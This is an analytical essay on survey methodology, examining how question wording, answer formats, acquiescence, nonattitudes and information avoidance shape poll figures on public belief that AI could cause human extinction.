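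Open questions have a different weakness because someone has to sort the answers into categories. A voter's answer of "robots taking our jobs" could be counted under the economy, unemployment or technology. Broad categories also rank higher than narrow ones. In Gallup's June figures, the government was the largest single category, but the economy came first once Gallup combined separate answers such as inflation, jobs and taxes.

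Finally, Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country "today", so people may leave out dangers they expect decades from now. Answers to the open-ended questions are good evidence that AI was not at the front of people's minds in June 2026, but not that people considered it unimportant. In The Argument's poll, 6% put AI in their top two issues, a small share but well above Gallup's figure.

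### Britain and other countries

Few comparable figures exist for other countries. The closest match is a British survey from YouGov (2023), which asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then to 17% by mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and the CAIS statement. Nuclear war was chosen by 55%. Americans gave almost the same answers two years later, with 16% choosing AI and 55% choosing nuclear war.

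The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11% over this period, so people seem to have changed their minds about what would probably cause extinction, not about how likely it is. The same shift could explain the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys.

In Britain, support for precautions against AI grew faster than fear of it. In 2023, 64% thought the government should have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. The same share wanted plans for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, and 62% wanted them for meteorites. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

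Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked people in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most pressing problem. The most common answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, and the United States was one of nine countries where politics came first.

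## How much do question wording and answer format inflate the figures?

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15% for the whole population. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said exactly zero. A journalist could therefore report the typical American's answer as 26%, 15% or about 1%.

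Two months earlier, the same organisation had asked for an answer in words instead of a percentage, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". If both polls measured the same opinion, at least 16% of adults would call extinction by AI "not at all likely" and also give it a chance of 15% or more. The earlier poll asked about nearer deadlines, which may account for some of the mismatch. But people also give mismatched words and numbers when judging a single risk. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, an online experiment about antibody tests, people rated their risk of catching the coronavirus both in words and on a percentage slider. Those who chose "no risk" gave a median of 12.5% on the slider, and their answers covered the full range from 0% to 100%.

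### Fifty-fifty answers

Some people who give a high number when a survey asks for a probability are only expressing that they have no idea. By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and the answers had an unusual spike at 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find the cause. The spike appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves, and it vanished when they saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it. Anyone who believed the probability was one half could still have chosen 50 on the scale, so the researchers concluded that some people had written "50" as short for "fifty-fifty", in the sense of "I don't know". People often used the phrase this way in interviews where they thought aloud as they answered.

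In a later study, *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether their number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. Answers from people who said this were also less informative, with weaker links to age, illness and visits to specialists, which should help predict survival.

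Fifty-fifty answers are most common among people who struggle with numbers and people with less education. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) had already found the link with difficulty with numbers. Such answers are probably also more common for questions about extinction than for questions about personal health, because most people know their own age and illnesses, but few have anything comparable to go on when they estimate the chance that AI ends humanity.

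Even a modest number of these answers can dominate an average. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people have no idea and write 50, while the other 70 think the chance is 1% and say so:

$$\text{mean} = 0.30 \times 50\% + 0.70 \times 1\% = 15.7\%$$

Suppose 70 of 100 people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, and the other 30, who have no opinion, answer 50%. The mean is 15.7%, though no one in the group thinks the chance is about 16%, and 15 of the 15.7 points come from the people with no opinion. The median is 1%, which works well here because the other 70 agree with each other. When sincere answers are spread out, fifty-fifty answers raise the median too, though usually by less than they raise the mean.

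Changing the answer format reduces the spike but may not correct the average. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, put eighteen questions, mostly about health, to 5,366 Dutch adults. They randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line with a magnifier that enlarged the area around the click. Answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% made up 31% of typed answers but only 5% of answers on either line. Much of this drop occurred because the lines recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a click near the middle might count as 50.37%. After rounding to whole numbers, the share was 32% for typed answers, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. The share of 50% answers fell by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

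The average probabilities in the Dutch study did not shift systematically between formats. An earlier paper, *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), suggests a reason. It examined how to redistribute the excess 50s, and its comparisons suggested that people who write "50" for "no idea" will choose almost any number when they have a line to click on. If those clicks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they still average 50, so the spike disappears from the chart but the people with no idea raise the mean as much as before.

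### Why estimates of rare events come out too high

People make mistakes in surveys for many reasons, such as misreading a question or clicking without thinking. Errors in the two directions can roughly cancel out when an event has a middling probability, but not when its probability is near zero. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points but upwards by as much as 99.9. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, in which estimates drift towards the middle, so people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

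Let $p$ be the sincere answer in per cent, and suppose that a share $q$ of people reply at random between 0 and 100. Random replies average 50, so

$$\text{mean} = (1-q)\,p + 50q.$$

If 95% of respondents sincerely put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other 5% pick a number from 0 to 100% at random, the mean is $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 50$, or about 2.6%, which is 26 times the sincere answer. If the sincere answer were 40%, the same share of random replies would raise the mean only to 40.5%. A pollster could reasonably ignore careless replies when asking about the next election, but such replies could account for nearly all of the mean when the question is about extinction. The median in the extinction example would still be 0.1%, because most respondents gave that answer.

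Careless replies alone are unlikely to explain the Rethink Priorities poll's median of 15%, however. The researchers dropped respondents who failed attention checks, and a few bad answers barely move a median. About 59% of respondents would have had to reply at random to raise the median to 15% if everyone else had answered 1%. More plausibly, many people meant "small but real" and picked a number like 10 or 15, which can look small on a scale that ends at 100.

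In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, tells an anecdote that fits this explanation. A New York Times podcast had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Karger says she replied that she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%. She apparently meant this to be reassuring, although taken literally it is roughly the chance of rolling a six with a die. The figure happens to match the public's median in the Rethink Priorities poll.

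Very small probabilities are also hard to express on a percentage scale. One in a million is 0.0001%, and hardly anyone who typed an answer in the Dutch study used a decimal. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which denies the risk, and 1%, which overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

Researchers have tried adding a magnifier to the answer scale that enlarges the range from 0% to 1%, but critics objected that it draws people towards low answers. One solution is to show the ordinary scale first and offer the magnifier only to people who answer between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that this produced fewer answers of 0% and that the finer answers better predicted attitudes and behaviour. In questions about extinction, this method could distinguish people who mean one in a hundred from people who mean one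 in a million, but it would not correct the answer of someone who says 15% and means "unlikely".

Pollsters can also ask for frequencies, such as the number of cases in 1,000. *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability* found that people's estimates of rare events were less biased when they had base rates (how often such events happen) in this form. A pollster could look up base rates for many accidents, but there are none for human extinction.

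### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found the most dramatic format effect. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risk of various catastrophes. For comparison, it asked a public sample of 912 college graduates, recruited through Prolific, for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, from any cause and from AI. It later asked the same group to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

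| Group and format | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage (median) | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples (median) | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

When the answer format was no longer a percentage, the public's median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. In the percentage format, online respondents had seemed to roughly agree with specialists. In the other format, the typical respondent considered extinction by AI less likely than a given newborn becoming president.

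The examples may have pushed the answers down, since a list with several tiny probabilities can make respondents think that a tiny probability is the right kind of answer. The institute checked this with another survey that left out the lowest examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest one still on the list. He said these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second interpretation is right, their answers mean only "very low", and the exact number depends on which examples the survey lists.

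The low answers are also hard to believe as forecasts. If the risk were constant over time, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. A respondent who understood this might well give a higher number, so it would be a mistake to treat the "1 in X" answers as corrections of biased percentage answers.

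Examples of known probabilities can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger warned that researchers do not yet know whether such examples improve estimates on average.

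The experiment also changed several things at once. The second survey used odds instead of percentages, added examples, and put the question to people who had already answered it. To separate the effects, researchers could give one group the examples as percentages and ask another for odds without examples. They could also test the formats on rare events whose frequency is known, as Karger's colleagues have begun to do. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

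When Karger gave the interview in 2024, no one had tried the "1 in X" format on the experts or superforecasters. Specialists have usually thought about the question before, so their answers may depend less on the format, but how much less is unknown. AI Impacts asked AI researchers different versions of its question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is some evidence that wording doesn't inflate the figures, but it doesn't test the effect of format, because every version asked for a percentage.

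### YouGov's test of its own question

Questions about concern seem less sensitive to wording than questions that ask for numbers. In response to criticism of its April 2023 poll, YouGov repeated the extinction question within days and again found 46% concerned. In the second poll, it moved the question about a pause, which mentioned "profound risks", and dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence. It began by asking about the chance of humanity ending for any reason within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. It also did not ask the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were.

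Even the split between "very" and "somewhat" concerned moved by only one point, so YouGov's original wording and question order probably did not create most of the concern. YouGov would have learned more by making one change at a time, because some of the changes may have cancelled each other out. Removing talk of "profound risks" should lower concern, while a series of questions about the end of the human race could raise it.

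YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. When the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause and their fears, the figures were 61% and 19%. When it also gave the critics' case, they were 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each group had only about 330 people, so the poll could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 6 points.

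The first poll also used the second of these wordings, and 69% supported a pause. Support was 8 points lower in the second poll, a bigger difference than any between the three wordings. The open letter calling for a pause was more recent news during the first poll, and the preceding questions were different. YouGov also surveyed all adults the first time but only adult citizens the second. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

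Naming a cause of extinction has a clearer effect. In the second poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 43% who were concerned about extinction in general. So at least 23% of adults were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but not about the human race ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific scenario more probable than a general event that includes it. The same effect probably raises the 46% figure for AI, but the poll provides no way to calculate by how much.

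### What "concerned" and "agree" leave open

Respondents can interpret a question that begins "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" in two ways. Some may report how worried they are given how likely they think the event is, while others may report how terrible it would be if it happened. Someone in the second group could sincerely answer "very concerned" about extinction by AI while putting the chance at one in a million.

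The other causes in YouGov's poll help show how common the second reading is. Extinction is equally final whatever causes it, so people who considered only how bad it would be should express about the same concern for every cause they think possible. But concern ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons and world war to 37% for an asteroid and 25% for an alien invasion. Most people must have been responding to something besides the outcome, such as how likely each cause seemed or how easily they could picture it. The ambiguity probably adds something to the 46%, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

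Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also inflate the figures, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Rethink Priorities partly checked for this when it polled the public on the CAIS statement. It asked people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied the order of the questions and of the answer options. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

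The word "agree" made little difference in these results. They do not rule out a habit of agreeing, because both questions presented the same statement and supporting it was the agreeable answer each time. The same people also answered both questions, so they may have wanted to be consistent. A better test would give half the sample the opposite statement, such as that the risk of extinction from AI deserves no special priority, or ask people to choose between the two.

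Suppose that a share $a$ of people say yes to everything and a share $t$ of the others sincerely agree. The poll will then record

$$A = a + (1-a)\,t.$$

In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, the shares who called two nearly contradictory predictions likely (that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and that it would become too advanced to control) added up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. If they did so only out of a habit of saying "likely", they would also have called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Removing them from the 53% who gave that answer leaves $(53-24)/76$, or about 38% of the remaining respondents. A loose understanding of "likely" could also explain the contradiction, so 38% isn't a better estimate of public opinion than 53%. The calculation does show that a tendency to say yes could turn a minority view into a majority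 one.

The AI Policy Institute's 84% is probably even more vulnerable to inflation, because its statement about losing control of AI had two parts, and respondents who agreed with either one had a reason to say yes.

### Which figures are still usable

None of the public's numerical probability estimates can be taken literally. When people were asked for a percentage, the median answer was 15% in one survey and 2% in another. When they were asked for "1 in X", it was 1 in 30 million. The samples and details differed, but ordinary differences between samples would not explain a gap this large. If a politician multiplied any of these numbers by the world's population to get an expected death toll, the result would mostly reflect how the question was asked.

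The numbers are better for comparing people than for measuring the size of a risk. Someone who says 20% is probably more worried about AI than someone who says 2%, even if neither number is a good estimate of the risk. In the Dutch study, people who ought to have expected a higher chance of dying, such as older people and the seriously ill, gave higher numbers in every format. Answers in words can be about as good for comparing people. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a 0-to-100 scale with two seven-point rating scales and found the rating scales just as reliable.

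Repeating a question with the same wording also removes part of the error. Using the earlier formula, if the share of random replies $q$ stays the same while the sincere answer moves from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the change in the mean is

$$(1-q)(p_2-p_1).$$

If 5% of people reply at random in both surveys, a real rise of 10 points would appear as 9.5, because the random replies add the same amount to each result and cancel out in the comparison. Answers to Rethink Priorities' repeated question about daily worry barely changed between April and June 2023. The chance that a randomly chosen adult in June was more worried than one in April was 52%, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no change.

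This depends on $q$ staying the same. If the share of people who write 50 for "no idea" in the first example fell from 30% to 20%, and the rest still said 1%, the mean would fall from 15.7% to 10.8%. Journalists would report that fear of extinction had dropped by nearly a third, although the only change was that a tenth of the public had gone from having no idea to thinking the chance was 1%. Publishing the full distribution would expose the mistake, and Rethink Priorities recommends showing it instead of a single average.

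YouGov's repeated question about extinction is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, and the results show no sign that concern rose between April 2023 and June 2025. The 46% figure still depends partly on how the question was asked, but the 2023 rerun suggests that what came before it in the questionnaire had little effect. The small rise in the researchers' mean between 2023 and December 2024 is also limited evidence of change, provided that the same kinds of people replied both times.

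## Do survey answers about extinction report beliefs that people hold?

Researchers have to interview the same people again to see how many switch sides while the poll total stays steady. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

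Converse doubted that many voters had changed their minds. If opinions had shifted gradually, a voter's 1958 answer would have predicted the 1960 answer better than the 1956 answer did, but the two predicted it equally well. He proposed that a "hard core" of voters held fixed opinions and that everyone else answered at random. Let $h$ be the share with fixed opinions on a question with two sides. Random answerers repeat themselves half the time, so

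$$h + \frac{1-h}{2} = 0.65, \quad\text{which gives}\quad h = 0.30.$$

On these assumptions, seven in ten voters had only a nonattitude to report. The model almost perfectly fitted answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and fitted answers on other issues a little less well. Converse thought a typical citizen had probably never considered the housing question and would not do so again "except when being interviewed". Much the same may be true of many people who tell a pollster how likely AI is to end humanity.

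He also picked out people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, the most stable thing he measured.

### Vague questions and mixed feelings

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen reanalysed Converse's data and attributed the inconsistency in voters' answers to vague questions. A voter with a settled view may still be unsure what a question means or which answer comes closest, and so answer differently the next time. Once Achen allowed for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

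The same interviews could support both men. Suppose every voter has a real leaning, but gives the answer that matches it only 77% of the time and the opposite answer the other 23%. The chance of taking the same side twice is then $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 0.65, as in Converse's data. A third interview doesn't help distinguish the two models, because if the two sides are equally popular, both models predict that just under half of voters will give the same answer all three times. An electorate in which 70% of people have no opinion can therefore look identical to one in which everybody has an opinion but expresses it unreliably.

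Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, arguing that most people have a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone asked about AI and extinction might remember a warning from Geoffrey Hinton one day and a chatbot that could not follow a recipe another day. Both thoughts are genuine, but an answer based on either would not report a settled belief. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

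In 2023, YouGov reran its extinction question with different surrounding questions and again found 46% concerned. This is mild evidence against an effect of that size for AI. A person's thoughts can still vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the questionnaire.

Some inconsistency seems to be normal even when people know what they want. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within a single survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Neither better wording nor prompting people with the same thought before both questions made a clear difference. In another test, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote four times on that basis. About 45% did not choose A all four times.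 Jenke and King conclude that human choices are partly random by nature.

Most of the questions behind the 23% figure asked people to choose between complicated invented options, so it may be too high a benchmark for a simple question about AI. But if a fifth of respondents switched sides on extinction between two interviews, that would not be enough to show that those people had no view.

Pollsters can reduce invented answers by offering "don't know" as a choice. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that this typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In October 2025, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, in response to a question that recorded no "not sure" answers. If 22% of respondents would have chosen "don't know", half of them from those who answered "likely" and half from those who answered "unlikely", the 53% would have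 been about 42%.

Smith also describes a Gallup poll in which 96% of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but 25% did not know whether it was balanced at the time. Of those who considered the matter very important, 65% knew the answer, compared with 85% of those who considered it unimportant. Strong concern is therefore poor evidence that a person has thought much about an issue.

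### What it could mean to believe in extinction

Suppose a voter named Maria tells a pollster that AI is likely to end humanity, and the next morning she increases her pension contributions. She meant her answer and would give it again. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have described several states of mind she could be in.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Maria's belief that the floor will hold her weight is intuitive, because she relies on it all day without putting it into words. A reflective belief is one she holds for a reason she could state, such as that famous scientists say so, even though she may only half understand the belief itself. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that people can be confident of a reflective belief and still do very little about it. One of his examples is the 2016 rumour that a pizzeria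 in Washington was holding children captive. One believer went there with a rifle, but others left one-star reviews. On this account, Maria does believe that AI will probably end humanity, but she plans her retirement using a separate, intuitive assumption that life will carry on.

If Daniel Dennett's idea of "belief in belief" applies to Maria, her answer is less sincere than it sounds, even to her. Dennett, writing about religion, noticed that people can be convinced that faith is good without having any. Maria may similarly think that a responsible, well-informed adult ought to take the danger from AI seriously, and so give the answer such a person would give. She would then believe that people should believe in the danger without believing in it herself, which doesn't conflict with her pension.

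Neil Van Leeuwen argues that much of what we call religious belief is a different attitude from factual belief. People act on factual beliefs in every setting and tend to revise them in response to evidence. They act on what he calls "religious credence" mainly in certain settings, such as a church service, and revise it less readily. It also helps mark them as members of a group. If this idea extends to AI, Maria might speak and act as though extinction were coming when she is with friends who share that view, but not at the bank. This could describe some people in communities that discuss AI risk constantly. It fits the typical poll respondent less well, since most people don't belong to such a group.

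Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a pattern of tendencies to act, reason and feel in certain ways. Maria has some of these tendencies. She sincerely says that extinction is likely, she feels uneasy when she reads about AI, and a disaster would not greatly surprise her. But she doesn't take extinction into account when she thinks about being 70. Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing and not believing, and that once we have described her tendencies, there is no further fact to discover. If he is right, there is no exact answer to how many of The Argument's 27% "really" believe in extinction.

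Maria's pension is consistent with all of these accounts, so it doesn't show which one is right. They differ more in what would change her answer. If she has a reflective belief, we would expect her to give any pollster the same answer for as long as she trusts the scientists. If she has belief in belief, her answer should follow what respectable people around her say. If she has something like religious credence, her answer should depend on whose company she is in.

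### Paying people for correct answers

When a survey question has a known answer, researchers can detect expressive answers more directly by paying people to answer correctly. Democrats and Republicans often disagree in surveys about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may sincerely believe their answers, or they may be showing support for their party.

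The political scientists Bullock, Gerber, Huber and Hill ran two experiments on how partisans answer factual questions about politics. In the first, as Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes it, they asked one group the questions in the usual way. They entered the other group in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with better odds for each correct answer, and the gap between the parties' answers shrank by more than half. In the second experiment, they also offered some people a smaller reward for admitting they did not know, and the gap shrank by about 80%.

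Paying only for correct answers gives partisans who don't know the answer no reason to stop guessing in their party's favour, because a guess might win money and a wrong one loses none. Paying for "don't know" as well gives them a reason to admit it. The larger drop therefore suggests that some of the remaining gap came from people who knew they had no belief about the facts.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked about the economy in two nationally representative surveys. They offered some people money for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Each method significantly reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Since the appeal worked without payment, many people had probably not been hiding a fact they knew, and Prior and colleagues conclude that partisans often treat a factual question as a request for their opinion. In the 2004 survey,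 the researchers also encouraged everyone to guess when unsure, so some of the remaining gap may have come from guessing.

Bullock and colleagues took their results as good news for democracy, because the parties appeared to disagree about the facts much less than surveys suggest. A post on Econlib (2013) objected that real elections resemble the unpaid condition. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by indulging a bias. If so, expressive answers can still matter in politics. A voter who calls extinction likely only to show dislike of technology companies might vote out of the same dislike.

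It is also unclear whether paying people for correct answers reveals what they believe. Someone who distrusts official unemployment figures may give the official number because the researchers will mark it as correct. The gap in answers then shrinks, but the person's belief stays the same. This problem would be worse with AI, where people may have to guess which experts the researchers trust.

### Why payment cannot settle an extinction question

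Suppose a pollster offers Maria a prize of $w$ dollars if she correctly says whether AI will cause human extinction by 2050. She thinks the probability is $p$. If she says yes and is right, neither she nor the pollster will be around for the prize. Her expected winnings are

$$\text{yes: } p \times 0 = 0, \qquad \text{no: } (1-p)\,w.$$

A respondent paid for correctly predicting whether humanity will go extinct can collect only if it survives. Answering "no" therefore pays better unless she is certain of extinction, so an experiment that paid for accuracy would push people towards "no" whether or not their original answers were sincere. Paying for an accurate percentage has the same flaw, because an answer of 0% earns the most if humanity survives.

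Researchers could pay for predictions about nearer events, such as whether an AI system will cause a specified number of deaths by the end of next year. This would show whether people who expect extinction also expect trouble that might precede it. However, someone can, without contradiction, expect a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Another approach is to pay the believer first. A researcher gives Maria \$100 now, and she promises to repay a larger sum in 20 years if humanity still exists. With an ordinary loan at 4% interest, she would repay about \$219. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, she should be willing to promise up to \$219 / 0.7, or about \$313. But she might also accept those terms because she badly needs \$100 today, so the researcher would have to compare them with what she would pay for an ordinary loan.

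Asking the same people again is cheaper than offering them a bet, and it can show whether their answers are stable. Stable answers may still be insincere, since someone who answers out of dislike for technology companies can dislike them just as much in July as in February.

### The same people asked about AI twice

The best recent evidence of this kind comes from *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. According to its topline report, 1,241 people took part both times, or 93% of the first group.

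In the spring, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, and in the summer 39% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Individuals were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers, where 1 would mean that spring answers predicted summer answers perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. The correlation was 0.66 when people reported how often they had used AI in the past month. Their opinions about AI's future were therefore about as steady as their reports of their own recent behaviour, though that behaviour may have changed between the surveys.

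Under Converse's harsh assumption that people either have a fixed opinion or answer at random, a correlation of 0.64 implies that about 64% of the people in the calculation have fixed opinions. The calculation includes only 1,089 people, probably because the others said "not sure" at least once. If those others had no fixed opinion, the share falls to about 56% of everyone interviewed twice. The corresponding share in Converse's typical example was 30%, but his interviews were two years apart, while Annenberg's were about four months apart.

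Opinions about data centres changed much more. Opposition to building them in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and Annenberg found about the same rise among people who answered both times. The correlation between their two answers was lower, at 0.55. Some of that instability must be real change, since random answers would not produce such a large shift in one direction. Data centres were also in the news, with protests in dozens of states.

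Even so, some Annenberg respondents gave opinions about AI after hearing little about it. In the summer survey, 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month said they had heard little or nothing about it. Yet 54% of these non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, and only 15% were unsure.

Neither survey asked about extinction. Converse found that answers were less stable on subjects more remote from people's lives, and human extinction is more remote than AI's effects on the country over ten years. A correlation somewhat below 0.64 is therefore a reasonable guess for an extinction question asked over the same period.

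### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked about extinction twice, but only about an hour apart. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

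Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range again, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
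| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

People who knew least about the arguments changed their answers most. Random answers would have gone down about as often as up, so these people were evidently responding to what they had heard. Zaller and Feldman's account fits this well. An hour of arguments can more easily sway someone who has thought little about a subject than someone who has already heard them.

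Kestin and Soares interpret the shift as a change in people's beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But confidence would also rise if people just had more to say about the subject. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later, so it can't show whether the new answers lasted. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard.

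The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their median estimate before it started was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Yet only 17% were very or completely confident in their first answer. Some may also have chosen the middle range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", to mean that they had no idea. If people this interested in the subject were so unsure, most of the public probably doesn't have a firm estimate.

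### How much of the public's answer is a held belief?

Most people who express general unease about AI seem to feel it. Annenberg's respondents gave fairly similar answers months apart. On Converse's strict assumptions, more than half of them had a settled view of AI's impact, favourable or not.

The belief that AI will probably end humanity seems to be much less common than polls suggest. Converse found that people who raised an issue without prompting gave the steadiest answers, and the closest equivalent is the Existential Risk Observatory's open question about the likeliest causes of extinction. In April 2023, 12% of its respondents named AI, while 44% of Americans told YouGov that extinction by AI was likely. Even if all of the 12% were among the 44%, they would make up only about a quarter of that group. In the latest figures, 24% named AI and 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity,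 so the same calculation gives a little under half. These fractions are rough because the samples differ and a person could believe in the danger but name three other causes first.

Perhaps a quarter to a half of the people who call extinction likely already held something like that belief before the pollster asked, in most cases as a reflective belief. Most of the others probably had a real but vague worry about AI and said "likely" to express it, rather than answering at random. To check this estimate, a pollster could ask the same people the extinction question several times over a year, offer "don't know" as an answer, and ask them to explain their choice in their own words.

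## Are people avoiding a danger they believe in?

Maria, the voter who says extinction is likely but still pays into her pension, may find her belief too frightening to think about. For this explanation to be right, she must accept that AI could end humanity, find the thought distressing, and turn her attention elsewhere because of that distress. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because people also ignore dangers they accept for more ordinary reasons, such as needing to cook dinner.

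A person may scroll past an article about AI and extinction because reading it would be upsetting, or because it looks boring or useless. To tell avoidance from indifference, a researcher has to remove the ordinary reasons for not reading and see who still refuses.

### People who pay not to know

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on this behaviour from economics and psychology. It counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would turn it down even if getting it took no money, time or attention. A voter who has never heard the arguments about AI is therefore not actively avoiding them, and neither is one who ignores them to save time and attention for other things.

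Suppose that $V$ is how much the information would help a person make decisions, $c$ is the time and effort of reading it, $D$ is the distress it would cause, and $m$ is a payment for reading it. The person reads if

$$V + m > c + D.$$

When no payment is offered, a refusal shows only that effort and distress together outweigh the benefit. Suppose the information in the article is useless to both Maria and her neighbour Ben, and each would need \$2 to make up for the effort of reading it. Ben finds the subject dull but not upsetting, so his $D$ is zero. Maria's is \$15. Neither reads the article for free, but if a researcher offers each of them \$10, Ben reads it and Maria still declines.

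Under the formula, people who feel powerless would also be more likely to avoid learning about a danger. An ordinary voter can do little with what she learns about AI and extinction, so $V$ is small and even mild distress may lead her to avoid the subject.

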